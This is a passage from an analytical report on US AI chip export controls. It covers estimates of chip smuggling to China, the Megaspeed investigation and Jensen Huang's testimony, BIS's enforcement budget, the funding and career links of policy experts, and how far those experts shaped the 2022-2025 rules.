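1. **Chips leaving lawful supply chains.** Epoch AI added up the cases alleged in indictments and press reports from 2024 and 2025, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It reduced this to allow for false allegations and chips that never arrived, then scaled it up for smuggling that nobody has discovered. The result was about 530,000.
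2. **Chips on sale in China.** Like Grunewald and Fist, it multiplied the number of dealers by their yearly sales, then added an allowance for buyers who do without dealers. This gave about 700,000.

Combining the two, Epoch AI arrived at 660,000 H100-equivalents through the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

| | Chips in 2024 | Chips in 2025 | H100-equivalents, both years |
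|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist | 140,000 | No estimate | No estimate |
| ChinaTalk | Uses the CNAS figure | 216,000 | 452,000 |
| Epoch AI | 169,000 | 280,000 | 663,000 |

The estimates agree fairly well, but they are not independent. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI took much of its dealer model from the same paper. Customs records are more independent. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At the price per unit of computing power in the largest US prosecution, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents. That is consistent with smuggling on the scale of the other estimates but doesn't prove it, because two countries' trade records often disagree for innocent reasons and not every server contains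 AI chips.

### Why the ranges are so wide

The cases of the server maker Super Micro and the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed account for almost 90% of the 282,000 H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's list. Both are uncertain. Epoch AI assumes that between half and all of the Super Micro servers in question went to China, and that between zero and 50,000 of Megaspeed's chips did. Taking the middle of each range and cutting the total by a fifth to allow for inaccurate reporting leaves roughly 150,000.

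The next step, estimating what share of all smuggling journalists and investigators have found, affects the total much more. If they have found 80%, the true total is about 190,000. At 25% it is about 600,000, and at 10% it is 1.5 million. Epoch AI considers all of these possible. Its middle value of 25% is based partly on research into how often tax evasion and corporate fraud are discovered, which is a reasonable place to look but weak evidence about chip smuggling. More cases will not necessarily narrow the range, because a new indictment could reflect either more smuggling or better detection.

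### What the median implies for China

Feith's figure of a third of China's compute corresponds to this median, which is also three times the computing power of all the H20s that China imported legally before the United States restricted them in April 2025. Across Epoch AI's range, smuggled chips would make up from about a fifth to more than half of China's compute. These figures exclude chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries.

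If the median estimate is right, perfect enforcement would have cut China's compute by a third and raised the ratio of US to Chinese compute by half. By the formula used earlier, Chinese models would then have lagged US models by about two more months if effective compute grows tenfold a year, or a little over four more months if it grows threefold. Chinese companies could also have run only two-thirds as many copies of their models.

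Grunewald and Fist estimated a smaller share for 2024. In their estimate, smuggled chips made up 10% of the training compute China acquired that year and 6% of the inference compute, though the training share could have been as high as 40%. The estimates differ partly because smugglers seem to have moved more chips, and better ones, in 2025. Blackwell chips make up about half of Epoch AI's estimated total for 2025.

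### The main prosecutions

By mid-November 2026 the Trump administration had brought charges against 17 people in six investigations, over semiconductors worth billions of dollars. The figures come from a joint statement by the Commerce Department and the Department of Justice (2026), as summarised by the Taiwanese journalist 黃 (2026), in *Megaspeed案 美轉刑事調查*. The largest cases, in the United States and elsewhere, differ enormously in size:

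| Case | Chips allegedly diverted | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Super Micro employees (US) | About 80,000, half of them B200s | $2.5 billion |
| Three people arrested in Singapore | About 15,600 H100s | $390 million |
| Hao Global (US) | 1,776 H100s | Not listed |
| ALX Solutions (US) | About 1,600 H100s | Not listed |
| Janford Realtor (US) | 400 A100s | Not listed |

The chip counts come from Epoch AI. Courts have not yet tested most of the allegations, though the Hao Global figure comes from a plea deal. In the Super Micro indictment, prosecutors identified only $510 million of servers as having reached China, in April and May 2025, but they also wrote that most of the servers ordered at the defendants' direction went there.

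Small purchases add little to the totals. The research group C4ADS (2026) found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. The Super Micro case was worth about 1,500 times as much.

### The Megaspeed affair

Megaspeed began as an offshoot of a Chinese gaming company and took its present name in March 2023. From then until November 2025, it imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware through its affiliates, according to Bloomberg figures cited in *Megaspeed on US blacklist* (Liang, 2026). Bloomberg called it the largest buyer of Nvidia chips in South-East Asia.

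One of the two allegations against Megaspeed is that it moved chips to China. Bloomberg counted at least 136,000 imported processors, but Nvidia found the equivalent of only about 86,000 when it inventoried Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI's estimate of 50,000 is the difference between those counts. The missing chips could be in China, in storage, or somewhere the inventory did not cover.

The other allegation is that Megaspeed was really a Chinese company, in which case it needed a licence for advanced chips even if they never left Malaysia. McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, sets out the evidence, much of it from The New York Times. In November 2023, three weeks after the United States extended its chip controls to Chinese-owned companies everywhere, a new Singapore company took over Megaspeed from a holding company linked to Alice Huang,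 one of its executives. Four days later Megaspeed, which had no customers, became a certified Nvidia cloud partner. It ended the year with $5.7 million in cash, then won a large commitment from Alibaba and billions of dollars in financing. Renting chips to Alibaba was lawful at that point if the chips stayed abroad and Megaspeed was truly Singaporean, so the case depends heavily on who controlled it.

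Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. On 12 November 2026 it said it had hired a US law firm to count its chips and review its compliance with export controls.

#### The government's response

According to the joint statement, the Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024 after its own monitoring detected suspicious activity. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for its sales records. In June Nvidia put Megaspeed on a "no sell" list, and BIS officials visited Megaspeed with Singapore's authorities and interviewed Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

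The New York Times gave a different account on 9 November 2026. It reported that Commerce halted its inquiry in 2025 and passed the case to the Justice Department after Nvidia's general counsel contacted investigators and said senior Commerce officials had approved the contact. Commerce officials replied that their superiors had neither told investigators to share information with Nvidia nor interfered in the case. EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026) attributes the pause to the Justice Department. EconoTimes' *U.S. Justice Department Leads Criminal Probe Into Megaspeed Chip Sales* (2026) reports that Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat from Washington state, has also challenged Commerce's handling of the company.

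Commerce did not restrict Megaspeed until 23 November 2026, when BIS added it and six related companies to the Entity List. The six include a Singapore company owned by Alibaba that had a financial arrangement with one of Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiaries. BIS will normally refuse licences to supply any of the seven with controlled goods. It cited a "significant risk" of diversion, and Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out that BIS does not say in the rule that any diversion took place.

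Nvidia had stopped selling directly to Megaspeed 17 months before the listing. McGuire says Megaspeed kept receiving Nvidia chips from other suppliers in the meantime, possibly including Aivres, the US affiliate of a blacklisted Chinese server maker. US rules do not stop companies from selling AI chips to Chinese-owned firms inside the United States.

#### Jensen Huang's resignation, return and testimony

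The affair involved Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, because he had close personal ties to Alice Huang. He resigned in November, and the board reinstated him less than two weeks later, a few hours before Commerce announced the listing, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026). Some reports alleged that Alice Huang worked for Chinese intelligence. The Chinese government denies this, and the Justice Department has not said whether it is true. Megaspeed says Alice Huang left the company in August 2025.

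Members of two House committees interviewed Jensen Huang in private on 1 December. In a statement to Congress, he said he did not believe he had given Alice Huang sensitive information or that Megaspeed had diverted chips to China (Stanciuc, 2026, *Jensen Huang tells Congress 'national security must set the boundaries'*). Two days later he was the only witness at a public Senate hearing on export controls (Edser, Fox and colleagues, 2026, *Live*, PC Gamer).

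At the Senate hearing, Jensen Huang said he had probably become aware of possible smuggling around 2025, the same year he publicly denied there was any evidence of it. Senators repeatedly asked how many chips had gone to Megaspeed, and McGuire calls Huang's answers "evasive and noncommittal". Huang also said Nvidia could not be held responsible for the companies its customers resold chips to. Senators of both parties were hostile. In the transcript by Decoding Fox News, Senator Gallego points out that spies influence their targets as well as gather information from them, and that Huang was lobbying Congress at the time.

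After both appearances, the public still does not know how many chips Megaspeed received in total, how many of them are in China, who controlled the company or what Nvidia knew about it. The joint statement of 16 November announced no charges in the case. On 1 December, EconoTimes' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang to Face Congress Over Megaspeed Probe* (2026) noted that public records did not establish that any of Megaspeed's chips had gone to China illegally.

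### BIS's budget and staff

In June 2025, a year after Hammond and Grunewald asked Congress for more money for BIS, Grunewald and Fist reported that its budget was still $191 million. The White House had by then requested $313 million for fiscal year 2026, a 64% increase. In 2024, $55 million of the budget went to enforcement. CSIS's *Mismatch of Strategy and Budgets in AI Chip Export Controls*, written that year, counted fewer than 600 employees to oversee all US exports of dual-use goods, and chips are one of hundreds of categories of those goods.

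The shortage of enforcement staff is worst in the regions where chips are smuggled. In mid-2025 BIS had six export control officers for all of East, South and South-East Asia. One of them covered South-East Asia and Australasia, a region that includes four of the five countries whose AI chip imports have needed a licence since November 2026. Chinese law and a US-Chinese agreement also limit what BIS can investigate inside China. Grunewald and Fist estimate that smugglers can spend more than 15 times as much on moving AI chips as BIS can spend on stopping them.

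The $122 million increase the White House requested is small compared with the trade it is meant to police, at less than 3% of the value of Megaspeed's imports. Grunewald and Fist think extra money would pay for itself in fines, since several of the smuggling cases reported in 2024 could each have led to penalties of more than $200 million. The joint statement says Commerce's fines have already reached a record, 18 times those under Biden. But BIS can collect fines far more easily from a US server maker than from a shell company in Malaysia that has already closed.

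### Whether smuggling makes the controls futile

Critics of the controls can point out that smuggling grew as the rules tightened. After the US government stopped H20 sales in April 2025, smugglers moved over $1 billion of AI chips into China in about three months, according to a Financial Times investigation cited by Epoch AI. Demand for smuggled chips seemed to fall once the government lifted the restriction, so legal sales may reduce smuggling. That would help Nvidia and the rule of law, but it would not reduce the amount of compute in China, which is what advocates of the controls care about.

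Prices are a better test of whether the controls limit supply. If Chinese buyers could get all the chips they wanted, smuggled chips would cost little more than lawful ones. Grunewald and Fist found that in 2024 smuggled chips were not much more expensive than chips in the United States and arrived within weeks, which is evidence against the view that the controls were working well at the time. In Epoch AI's cases, the mark-up varies widely. One broker sold chips worth $180 million for $230 million, and another sold about $50 million worth for $103 million.

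A leaky control of this kind works much like a tax. At the first broker's prices, a Chinese developer's budget buys about a fifth less computing power, and at the second's it buys about half as much. Many deals were for only hundreds or a few thousand chips at a time, so building a cluster of tens of thousands this way is slow. In September 2024, DeepSeek's founder said that money had never been the company's problem but "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". The controls do limit Chinese developers, though much less than a ban is supposed to.

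Supporters of the controls conclude that the government should enforce them properly. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* (March 2025) says the policy can succeed only if the government prevents large-scale smuggling and keeps Huawei and SMIC from making a viable alternative. Known smuggling cases give supporters some hope because they suggest that a few very large operations carry most of the chips. If so, BIS does not need to catch every reseller with a dozen H100s, and large operations need financing, warehouses and thousands of servers, which are hard to hide. But the known cases may exaggerate the share carried by large operations, because investigators and journalists are more likely to notice big schemes.

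More money alone would not have solved the Megaspeed case. Commerce had noticed the company by 2024 and inspected it in June 2025, but took another 17 months to add it to the Entity List. Prosecutors may have asked for time, though the inspection and an interview had left little secrecy to protect. Officers and software help BIS find suspicious buyers, but even with location verification, senior officials would still decide whether to cut a buyer off, and they may have diplomatic or commercial reasons to wait.

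The law also gives exporters little reason to look closely at their customers. A company commits a crime only if it breaks the rules wilfully, so it is safer if it doesn't know where its chips end up. BIS can impose civil penalties without proving that a company knew, but is reportedly reluctant to do so. In December 2024 the majority staff of a Senate subcommittee recommended that BIS treat a violation as "knowing" when a company has failed to investigate obvious warning signs. This change would cost the government very little, and it would have given Megaspeed's suppliers a reason to ask how a company with $5.7 million in cash could buy billions of dollars' worth of chips.

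## Who pays the experts and where they work next

Much of the research on smuggling and enforcement comes from institutes that want stricter controls, and much of the case against controls comes from Nvidia, which would earn more without them. Critics of each side say that money explains its position. Both accusations have some truth, though some parts are much better supported than others.

### Open Philanthropy's grants

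Critics of the institutes most often name the donor Open Philanthropy, which became Coefficient Giving in 2025. It distributes the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife. It has given away more than $8 billion since 2014, according to *英伟达听证会背后，Anthropic派系的五年围猎* (Sleepy, 2026), a Chinese article that accuses an "Anthropic faction" of hunting Nvidia for five years.

Moskovitz has publicly identified with effective altruism, a movement that tries to find how to do the most good with limited money and time. Many of its followers think advanced AI could destroy humanity unless researchers find ways to control it (Forlini, 2026, *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*). Open Philanthropy lists most of its grants to chip researchers under risks from advanced AI.

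The amounts appear in grant notices such as *Georgetown University*, from Open Philanthropy, and *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy*, from Good Ventures, the couple's own foundation. Recipients include the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, and RAND, a large research organisation that does much of its work for the US government.

| Recipient | Awarded | Amount | Published by |
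|---|---|---|---|
| CSET | January 2019 | $55 million over five years | Open Philanthropy |
| CSET | January 2021 | $8 million | Good Ventures |
| CSET | 2021 | $42 million | CSET |
| IAPS | January 2024 | $3.0 million | Good Ventures |
| IAPS | April 2024 | $0.8 million | Open Philanthropy |
| IAPS | April 2025 | $11.5 million over two years | Good Ventures |
| IST | March 2025 | $0.24 million | Good Ventures |
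| RAND | 2025 | $2.5 million | Open Philanthropy |

CSET's three grants total $105 million and IAPS's total about $15.3 million. Most of this was general support, which the institutes could spend on any of their work, and CSET studies much more than chips. CSET also has other donors. The Hewlett Foundation's *Georgetown University* lists $3 million in 2022 for CSET's programme on AI and cybersecurity.

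The IST grant is small but more specific. It pays for proposals to improve the enforcement of chip export controls, and IST's *AI Chip Export Control Initiative* credits the donor. Researchers studying why companies fail to comply with the controls are unlikely to conclude that the government should drop them, though the grant does not dictate their findings.

According to Sleepy, Moskovitz also invested in Anthropic, one of the companies that want tighter controls, as part of its $124 million funding round in May 2021. His foundation therefore pays for research whose recommendations could help a company he invested in, which is a conflict of interest. But this conflict can't explain why the foundation began funding the research, because the first CSET grant came more than two years before that round.

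CSET's record also counts against the idea that the donor dictated a ban. In 2021, when CSET already had most of this money, it still wanted China to keep buying advanced chips from the United States and its allies.

### The Foundation for American Innovation's donors

FAI has a much broader set of donors. FAI (2026) reported 2025 revenue of around $20 million, four times the previous year's. Foundations and non-profits gave 56%, industry and venture capital 31%, and individuals 13%. More than 150 donors contributed, but the average gift of $145,000 was almost six times the median of $25,000, so a few large donors must have supplied much of the money.

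The foundations that the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) names span the political range. The Sarah Scaife Foundation and the Stand Together Trust, part of Charles Koch's network, support many conservative and free-market groups. Hewlett and the John S. and James L. Knight Foundation are not conservative donors. The Packard Foundation's *The Foundation for American Innovation* lists a $1.7 million grant in 2025 for a project on the future of the federal government. FAI does not name the companies that gave the 31%, about $6 million, but it says several leading AI developers sponsored its 2025 gala.

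Open Philanthropy has also funded FAI, giving it $552,500 in June 2023 for policy work on AI safety and later an "exit grant" of $423,500, which Longterm Wiki dates to July 2024. Hammond and Grunewald published their article on BIS's budget between those two grants, so FAI and IAPS had a donor in common when their researchers made this joint argument. The August 2026 letter in which Hammond asked House leaders for three chip bills would be hard to attribute to Open Philanthropy's money. It came two years after the exit grant, when FAI's revenue was about 20 times the two grants combined.

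### From CSET to the White House and Anthropic

Jason Matheny ran the US intelligence agencies' research organisation before he founded CSET. Sleepy reports that in 2021 he joined the White House science and technology office, where he handled national security, and also took a post at the National Security Council. He became head of RAND in 2022. From September to December 2023 he was one of the first trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose Anthropic's board.

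Several CSET colleagues also moved into the Biden White House. Saif Khan, who wrote the 2019 paper on chipmaking machines, went to the National Security Council. So did Tarun Chhabra, who now runs national security policy at Anthropic. Ben Buchanan became the White House's special adviser on AI. Helen Toner, who had sat on OpenAI's board, stayed at CSET as director of strategy. She told Fortune (2025) that revoking the chip controls would be a "huge victory" for China and DeepSeek.

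Such moves are common in Washington, and few people knew much about both chips and security policy in 2021. Still, some of the people who studied the controls later helped run the policy, and one now works for a company that benefits from it. An official who hopes for such a job has a reason to please the company, although Chhabra's CSET work on national security began before Anthropic existed.

Much of the coalition falls outside the single faction, centred on Anthropic, that Sleepy infers from these careers. Feith and Pottinger worked on China in Trump's first term and did not come through CSET. In December 2025 Pottinger and Buchanan, who had served presidents of different parties, co-wrote an article opposing the H200 sales, according to the Hoover Institution's *Hoover Daily Report* (2025).

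### The Horizon fellowships

The non-profit Horizon Institute for Public Service places technology specialists in government offices and think tanks. A 1970 law lets non-profits pay the salaries of fellows who work in Congress or the administration. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reports that Horizon started with $2.9 million from Open Philanthropy and received another $11.8 million from Good Ventures in 2023. Millions more came through the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which passes on money from wealthy technology donors and also supports FAI.

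The Examiner counted nine fellows whom Horizon had placed in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. Others went to the White House and the Defense and Commerce departments, and RAND and the Heritage Foundation have also taken fellows. According to Horizon's own profiles, one fellow at the House Foreign Affairs Committee did work "supporting export controls" and another studied the controls at BIS. Both received offers to stay in government.

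The case that attracted the most attention involves Senator Banks's office, which had a Horizon fellow while it was drafting letters with Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, about Nvidia's business in China. In one, the Office of Senator Jim Banks (2025) called Nvidia's pursuit of Chinese sales "reckless and short-sighted". Banks then introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would have put US chip buyers ahead of foreign ones. His office did not answer when the Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped shape the bill. The timing makes that possible, but nothing published shows it, and Banks was so hostile to the Chinese government that he would probably have taken an interest in the subject without a fellow.

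Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told the Examiner that the AI industry was placing its staff in Congress to write laws about itself, and called this a conflict of interest. His description is imprecise because Horizon is not an AI company, but his more basic objection still applies, because an outside donor is paying people to work on laws in which the donor has an interest.

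Horizon replies that it takes no policy positions, does not screen applicants for their views, and lets hosts direct the fellows' work. A person close to the institute told the Examiner that some fellows are sceptical of export controls or effective altruism. This answers the suspicion that Horizon directs its fellows, but people worried about AI may still be more likely to apply.

Congress also has a shortage of expertise. Irwin (2026), in *Is a new job in Rep. Moran's office a sign*, found in October that no House member appeared to employ anyone to work only on AI. A single fellow can therefore matter a great deal in an office that might otherwise depend more on lobbyists.

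### Nvidia's revenue, lobbying and access

Nvidia has far more money at stake than any of the institutes. Jensen Huang estimated that the block on H20 sales could cost it $15 billion in revenue, which R&D World converts to about $10.9 billion in gross profit. The $15 billion is roughly a thousand times the total of the IAPS grants in the table. A later estimate put Nvidia's possible AI chip sales to China at up to $50 billion in a year.

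Nvidia used to be cautious about politics, but in January 2025 it attacked the Biden administration's diffusion rule as a "morass, drafted in secret" and praised Trump's first term, according to Fortune (2025). Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia gears up its influence in Washington, forming PAC* reports that the company has since formed a political action committee, which can collect employees' donations and give them to candidates.

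CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales* reported on 1 December 2026 that Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, had helped run a nearly $10.5 million lobbying effort to protect the industry's sales to China. He also helped direct lobbying at the Semiconductor Industry Association, where he has long been a board member. The association's objections to the Chip Security Act look less independent if Nvidia's top lawyer helped direct its lobbying.

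Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic also spent a combined total of about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 61% more than a year earlier, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*. That total covers every subject they lobbied on.

The $10.5 million is a tenth of what Open Philanthropy gave CSET. The comparison is rough because CSET's money paid for years of research on many subjects, but it weakens the idea that a few poorly funded researchers are up against a giant. Nvidia's greater advantage is access. Sources told CBS News that Teter spoke with government officials, including Commerce Secretary Lutnick, several times a day. According to a statement quoted in Tatlow's *Jensen Huang is back for Nvidia—and for US national security* (2026), Nvidia's board reinstated Huang in November with "input from senior levels of the United States government".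 CBS News' *Inside Trump's effort to reinstate Jensen Huang as Nvidia's CEO* reports that administration officials spent the preceding weekend planning his return and gave the company assurances.

Even so, the administration tightened the remote access rules four days before Huang returned.

Lobbying reports cover only part of what a company may spend to influence policy. US non-profits generally don't have to publish their donors' names, so outsiders cannot tell from public filings how much Nvidia or any other company gives to think tanks on either side of the debate.

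### "Doomers" and the fear of retaliation

In autumn 2025 Nvidia campaigned against the GAIN AI Act, presenting it as the product of left-wing paranoia among "AI doomers", people who fear that AI will destroy humanity. Donors with that fear do fund IAPS and Horizon, but the label did not fit the bill's main backers. Banks called the bill "simply an America First amendment", and its supporters on the right included Oren Cass and Matt Pottinger, according to The Washington Post's *Trump’s Nvidia decision puts spotlight on fight over chip exports*. Nvidia's campaign shocked Republicans who supported the measure.

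A year later, Trump administration officials were using similar language. In September 2026 the Department of War posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", which Forlini describes as part of an effort to discredit AI regulation. Labels like these may help explain why a person might want controls, but they have no bearing on how many chips Huawei can make.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that for months he had heard of widespread fear among think tank researchers who publish work against Nvidia's interests. These researchers, he wrote, had heard rumours that the company tried to get critics fired and encouraged hostile press articles about them. He also heard that large AI companies disagree with Nvidia's position on chips but stay quiet because they depend on it for supplies.

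Nvidia's public attacks on its critics are well documented. The reports of attempted firings are hearsay, and Adler himself says there is "no smoking gun of wrongdoing". He reports that people are afraid, which could be true even if Nvidia has never retaliated against anyone. Such fear would make the published research look more favourable to Nvidia than researchers' real opinions are. The public letters of July 2025 and June 2026 show that fear has not silenced everyone.

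### What AI companies gain from controls

In spring 2025, Anthropic publicly called for tighter chip controls and tougher enforcement, and described smugglers who hid chips in fake pregnancy bumps or packed them with live lobsters. Nvidia dismissed these stories as "tall tales" and accused Anthropic of trying to "manipulate regulators to capture victory in AI" (Nolan, 2025, *Nvidia slams Anthropic for telling ‘tall tales’*). Anthropic answered that national security matters more than any one company's interest.

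Nvidia is right that Anthropic has an interest in chip controls. Chinese developers with fewer chips are weaker competitors, and while chips are scarce, those that don't go to China may go to US developers. In *The biggest fear in the AI race is not sending chips*, Albergotti (2025) reports that executives at leading US AI companies expected H200 sales to bring new competition from companies such as Alibaba, mostly in other countries. Mueller, who directs the Internet Governance Project, argues in *Jensen Huang saga hides America's big chip blunder* that AI developers want controls partly as protection from competition.

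However, their interests are not identical. The Washington Examiner reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has argued that US companies are not short of high-end chips. His claim undercuts one of the usual reasons for keeping chips in the US.

Anthropic also spends money on politics. Sleepy reports that in 2026 the company made two gifts of $20 million to a non-profit run by Public First, a political group that supports AI safeguards, and that Amodei gave $1 million to the group's political action committee. Public First's Republican branch spent more than $260,000 to support Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska. Ricketts had chaired a hearing in December 2025 at which Chhabra, by then at Anthropic, urged Congress to block H200 sales. Two days later, Ricketts and a Democratic colleague introduced a bill to freeze the chip limits for 30 months.

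Sleepy also stresses that Amodei met Warren on 10 February 2026, that Warren and Banks then announced the AI OVERWATCH Act in the Senate, and that Anthropic's first $20 million gift followed within days. The dates show that Anthropic was in contact with the senators, but not that it persuaded them. Warren and Banks had been attacking Nvidia's Chinese business together since at least June 2025, and Ricketts introduced his bill before the group spent money on his campaign. It looks more like Anthropic was supporting politicians who already agreed with it.

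### What funding can show about an argument

Donors can change the debate over chip controls by choosing which researchers to fund, even if no researcher changes their mind. Suppose 50 researchers support controls and 50 oppose them, and donors pay 20 of the supporters and five of the opponents to work on the subject full-time. Readers will then see about four times as much research in favour of controls as against them, though the researchers are sincere and evenly split. The number of institutes on one side is therefore poor evidence that the side is right.

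Agreement among groups with different donors is better evidence. FAI takes money from conservative foundations and industry, and Hammond still wants to keep chips from China. Heritage's lobbying affiliate and American Compass signed the same letter. At the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank that usually favours free markets, Scissors and Wong accuse Washington of knowingly protecting loopholes for China to exploit. These groups disagree about much else, including whether AI is dangerous.

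These experts are less independent of one another than they appear. Hewlett funds both CSET and FAI, Heritage has hosted a Horizon fellow, and researchers from different institutes write papers and sign letters together. They also rely on the same few estimates of smuggling and of Huawei's production, so an error in one estimate would mislead all of them.

Some claims in the debate can be checked without knowing who paid for them. The H20's memory bandwidth is on its datasheet, and forecasts of Huawei's 2028 output can be compared with what the company makes that year. Funding deserves more weight when a claim rests on a judgement that nobody can test yet. Anthropic's argument depends on how soon AI will transform research, and Nvidia's depends on whether chips sold now will still keep China dependent in ten years. Each company has a strong financial reason to prefer its own answer.

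## How far the experts have changed US policy

The institutes' influence is easy to overstate. When the government adopts a rule that a think tank asked for, the think tank has a reason to claim credit, and the rule's opponents have a reason to agree because they can then blame a small group of activists. But officials might have written much the same rule without any advice.

Experts reach officials by publishing estimates that others can quote, testifying, signing public letters and proposing bills. Feith, for example, gave the Senate Banking Committee figures on smuggling and Huawei's output. Some experts take government jobs, a few of them through the Horizon fellowships, and help write the rules. Nvidia has also responded to this work, asking Hammond for a meeting within an hour of his publishing a report on chip smuggling in March 2025, according to the magazine The Wire China.

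Experts deserve credit for a decision only if:

1. their advice came first;
2. the decision matches the advice in its details, and not only in its general direction; and
3. other forces would probably not have led to the same decision anyway.

Dates usually show whether experts recommended a policy before the government adopted it, and the text of a rule shows how closely it follows their advice. Judging what the government would have done without that advice always involves some guesswork.

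### The 2022 and 2023 rules

The October 2022 rule is the experts' clearest success. CSET had been studying controls on chipmaking tools since 2019, and the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence recommended export controls on China in March 2021. By the end of that year, McGuire, who had led the commission's research, was working in the Biden administration alongside Buchanan, Chhabra, Khan and Matheny from CSET. According to The Wire China, they had instructions to start on controls for these tools as early as the presidential transition. Chhabra then did much of the work of getting four departments to cooperate.

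The rule follows the published advice closely on chipmaking tools but goes well beyond it on chips, since CSET in 2021 still wanted China to keep buying advanced chips from the United States and its allies. The ban on AI chips began as an extension of the tools plan, which officials worked out inside the government. CSET's study of the Chinese military's chip purchases contains some of the best evidence for a countrywide ban, but it came out in June 2022, and Biden had approved the controls by early that year. Allen wrote his CSIS paper explaining the rule afterwards.

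Some tightening was likely no matter who held these jobs. Trump's first administration had already blacklisted Huawei and SMIC, and in 2020 it used the foreign direct product rule to stop TSMC from supplying Huawei. McGuire told The Wire China that the analysts had noticed a chokepoint and Trump's officials had shown that the government had the legal tools to use it. Biden wanted narrow controls but told his staff to "go for the jugular" in technological competition with China more broadly. Officials also wanted to act before Chinese companies could buy the H100, which was about to enter full production. China's military exercises around Taiwan in August 2022 added to the urgency.

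None of this required a ban on selling advanced AI chips to anyone in China, and the ban surprised people who followed the industry. A different group of officials might well have only tightened the rules for military buyers and blacklisted a few more companies. The experts therefore probably had a large effect on the rule's scope while serving as officials.

The October 2023 rule owes less to outside advice, because the gap in the first rule was obvious once Nvidia began selling the A800 and H800. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* criticises the first rule for relying too much on the speed of a chip's links to other chips, which manufacturers could understate or make adjustable after the sale. It also says officials underestimated what Chinese developers could do with large numbers of weaker chips.

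Officials disagreed more about where to set the new limit. Commerce, under Secretary Gina Raimondo, proposed letting Nvidia sell China a chip roughly as good as the A800. The White House, where several former CSET researchers had taken jobs, and the three other departments involved rejected the proposal. Congress was also pressing for tighter controls. In a review published in 2023, Michael McCaul, the Republican who then chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, accused BIS of too often putting companies' interests ahead of national security.

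RAND's part in these rules is harder to establish. RAND's head, Matheny, has reportedly said that its analyses informed new controls, but the remark is unconfirmed and too vague to test, since "informed" could mean that RAND supplied a threshold or that it supported a decision officials had already made. The Wire China's account of the 2023 dispute gives RAND no role.

### How the experts lost their access in 2025

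Trump's second administration removed many of the people who had worked on the controls, although many former officials had expected it to be stricter than Biden's. One former official compared the result to building "a nonproliferation regime with no physicists". In April 2025 Trump dismissed Feith, whom he had appointed to the National Security Council (NSC) only months earlier, after a meeting with the far-right activist Laura Loomer. The administration later closed Feith's technology directorate, which had helped design the Biden rules, and replaced it with a team working on supply chains. In July the State Department closed its office for critical and emerging technology. BIS lost at least 30% of the staff who worked on export control policy and licences.

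Decisions moved to a few people, especially Lutnick at Commerce and Sacks at the White House. The experts had been most effective when they held government jobs, and they lost that influence along with the jobs. Outside experts could still write reports and letters, but there were fewer officials who could turn a proposal into a rule.

Trade talks weakened the experts' position further. In May 2025 the United States restricted exports of chip design software because China had held back rare earths and magnets. Staff at the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had no part in drafting the restrictions. The United States lifted them in July, after China agreed to resume some sales. Matthew Axelrod, who ran export enforcement at BIS under Biden, told The Wire China that until then the United States had consistently denied using export controls for economic leverage.

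When negotiators began treating export controls as something to trade, they undercut the experts' main argument, which is that some chips are too dangerous to sell at any price. In such negotiations, even a very good paper on the H20's memory bandwidth only helps them decide how many rare earths to ask for in return.

The experts kept some influence. Ball helped write the AI Action Plan of July 2025, which kept the existing controls and recommended new ones on components for chipmaking tools. But about a month later, a former Commerce official complained that many of the administration's major proposals had not materialised. Ball called the idea that the controls were about the Chinese military "a nice lie", and thought they were really about economic competition. That view makes it easier to justify trading the controls for other economic benefits.

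### The H20, the GAIN AI Act and the H200

Specialists had known since 2023 that the H20 was good at inference, and they warned about it well before the April 2025 decision to block its sale. It is much less clear that their warnings caused the decision, because DeepSeek's R1 had alarmed Washington in January and Biden officials say they would eventually have restricted the H20 too.

The experts lost the second round. Their letter of July 2025 came after Nvidia announced that sales of the H20 would resume, so they were trying to undo a decision. The government asked Nvidia and AMD for a 15% cut of their sales rather than blocking the chip again. On 11 August Trump called the H20 "obsolete", and two analysts told The Wire China that his language resembled Nvidia's private talking points. Judged by how closely policy matched their advice, Nvidia had more influence than the experts. Caputo and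 Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, write that Huang had largely convinced Trump and Lutnick that sales of weaker chips would keep China dependent. But the administration also wanted rare earths, so it might have allowed the sales even if Huang had been less persuasive.

That autumn, the experts turned to Congress. The GAIN AI Act would have required chipmakers to fill orders from US customers before selling advanced AI chips to China and other countries of concern. For example, a company able to make 100,000 chips could have sold 10,000 to China if US customers ordered 90,000, but none if they ordered 120,000. The Act would therefore have worked as a ban during a shortage and had little effect once supply caught up. Chips were in short supply at the time. Nvidia's Blackwell chips had been booked out about a year ahead in late 2024, and Huang had recently told investors that "everything's sold out".

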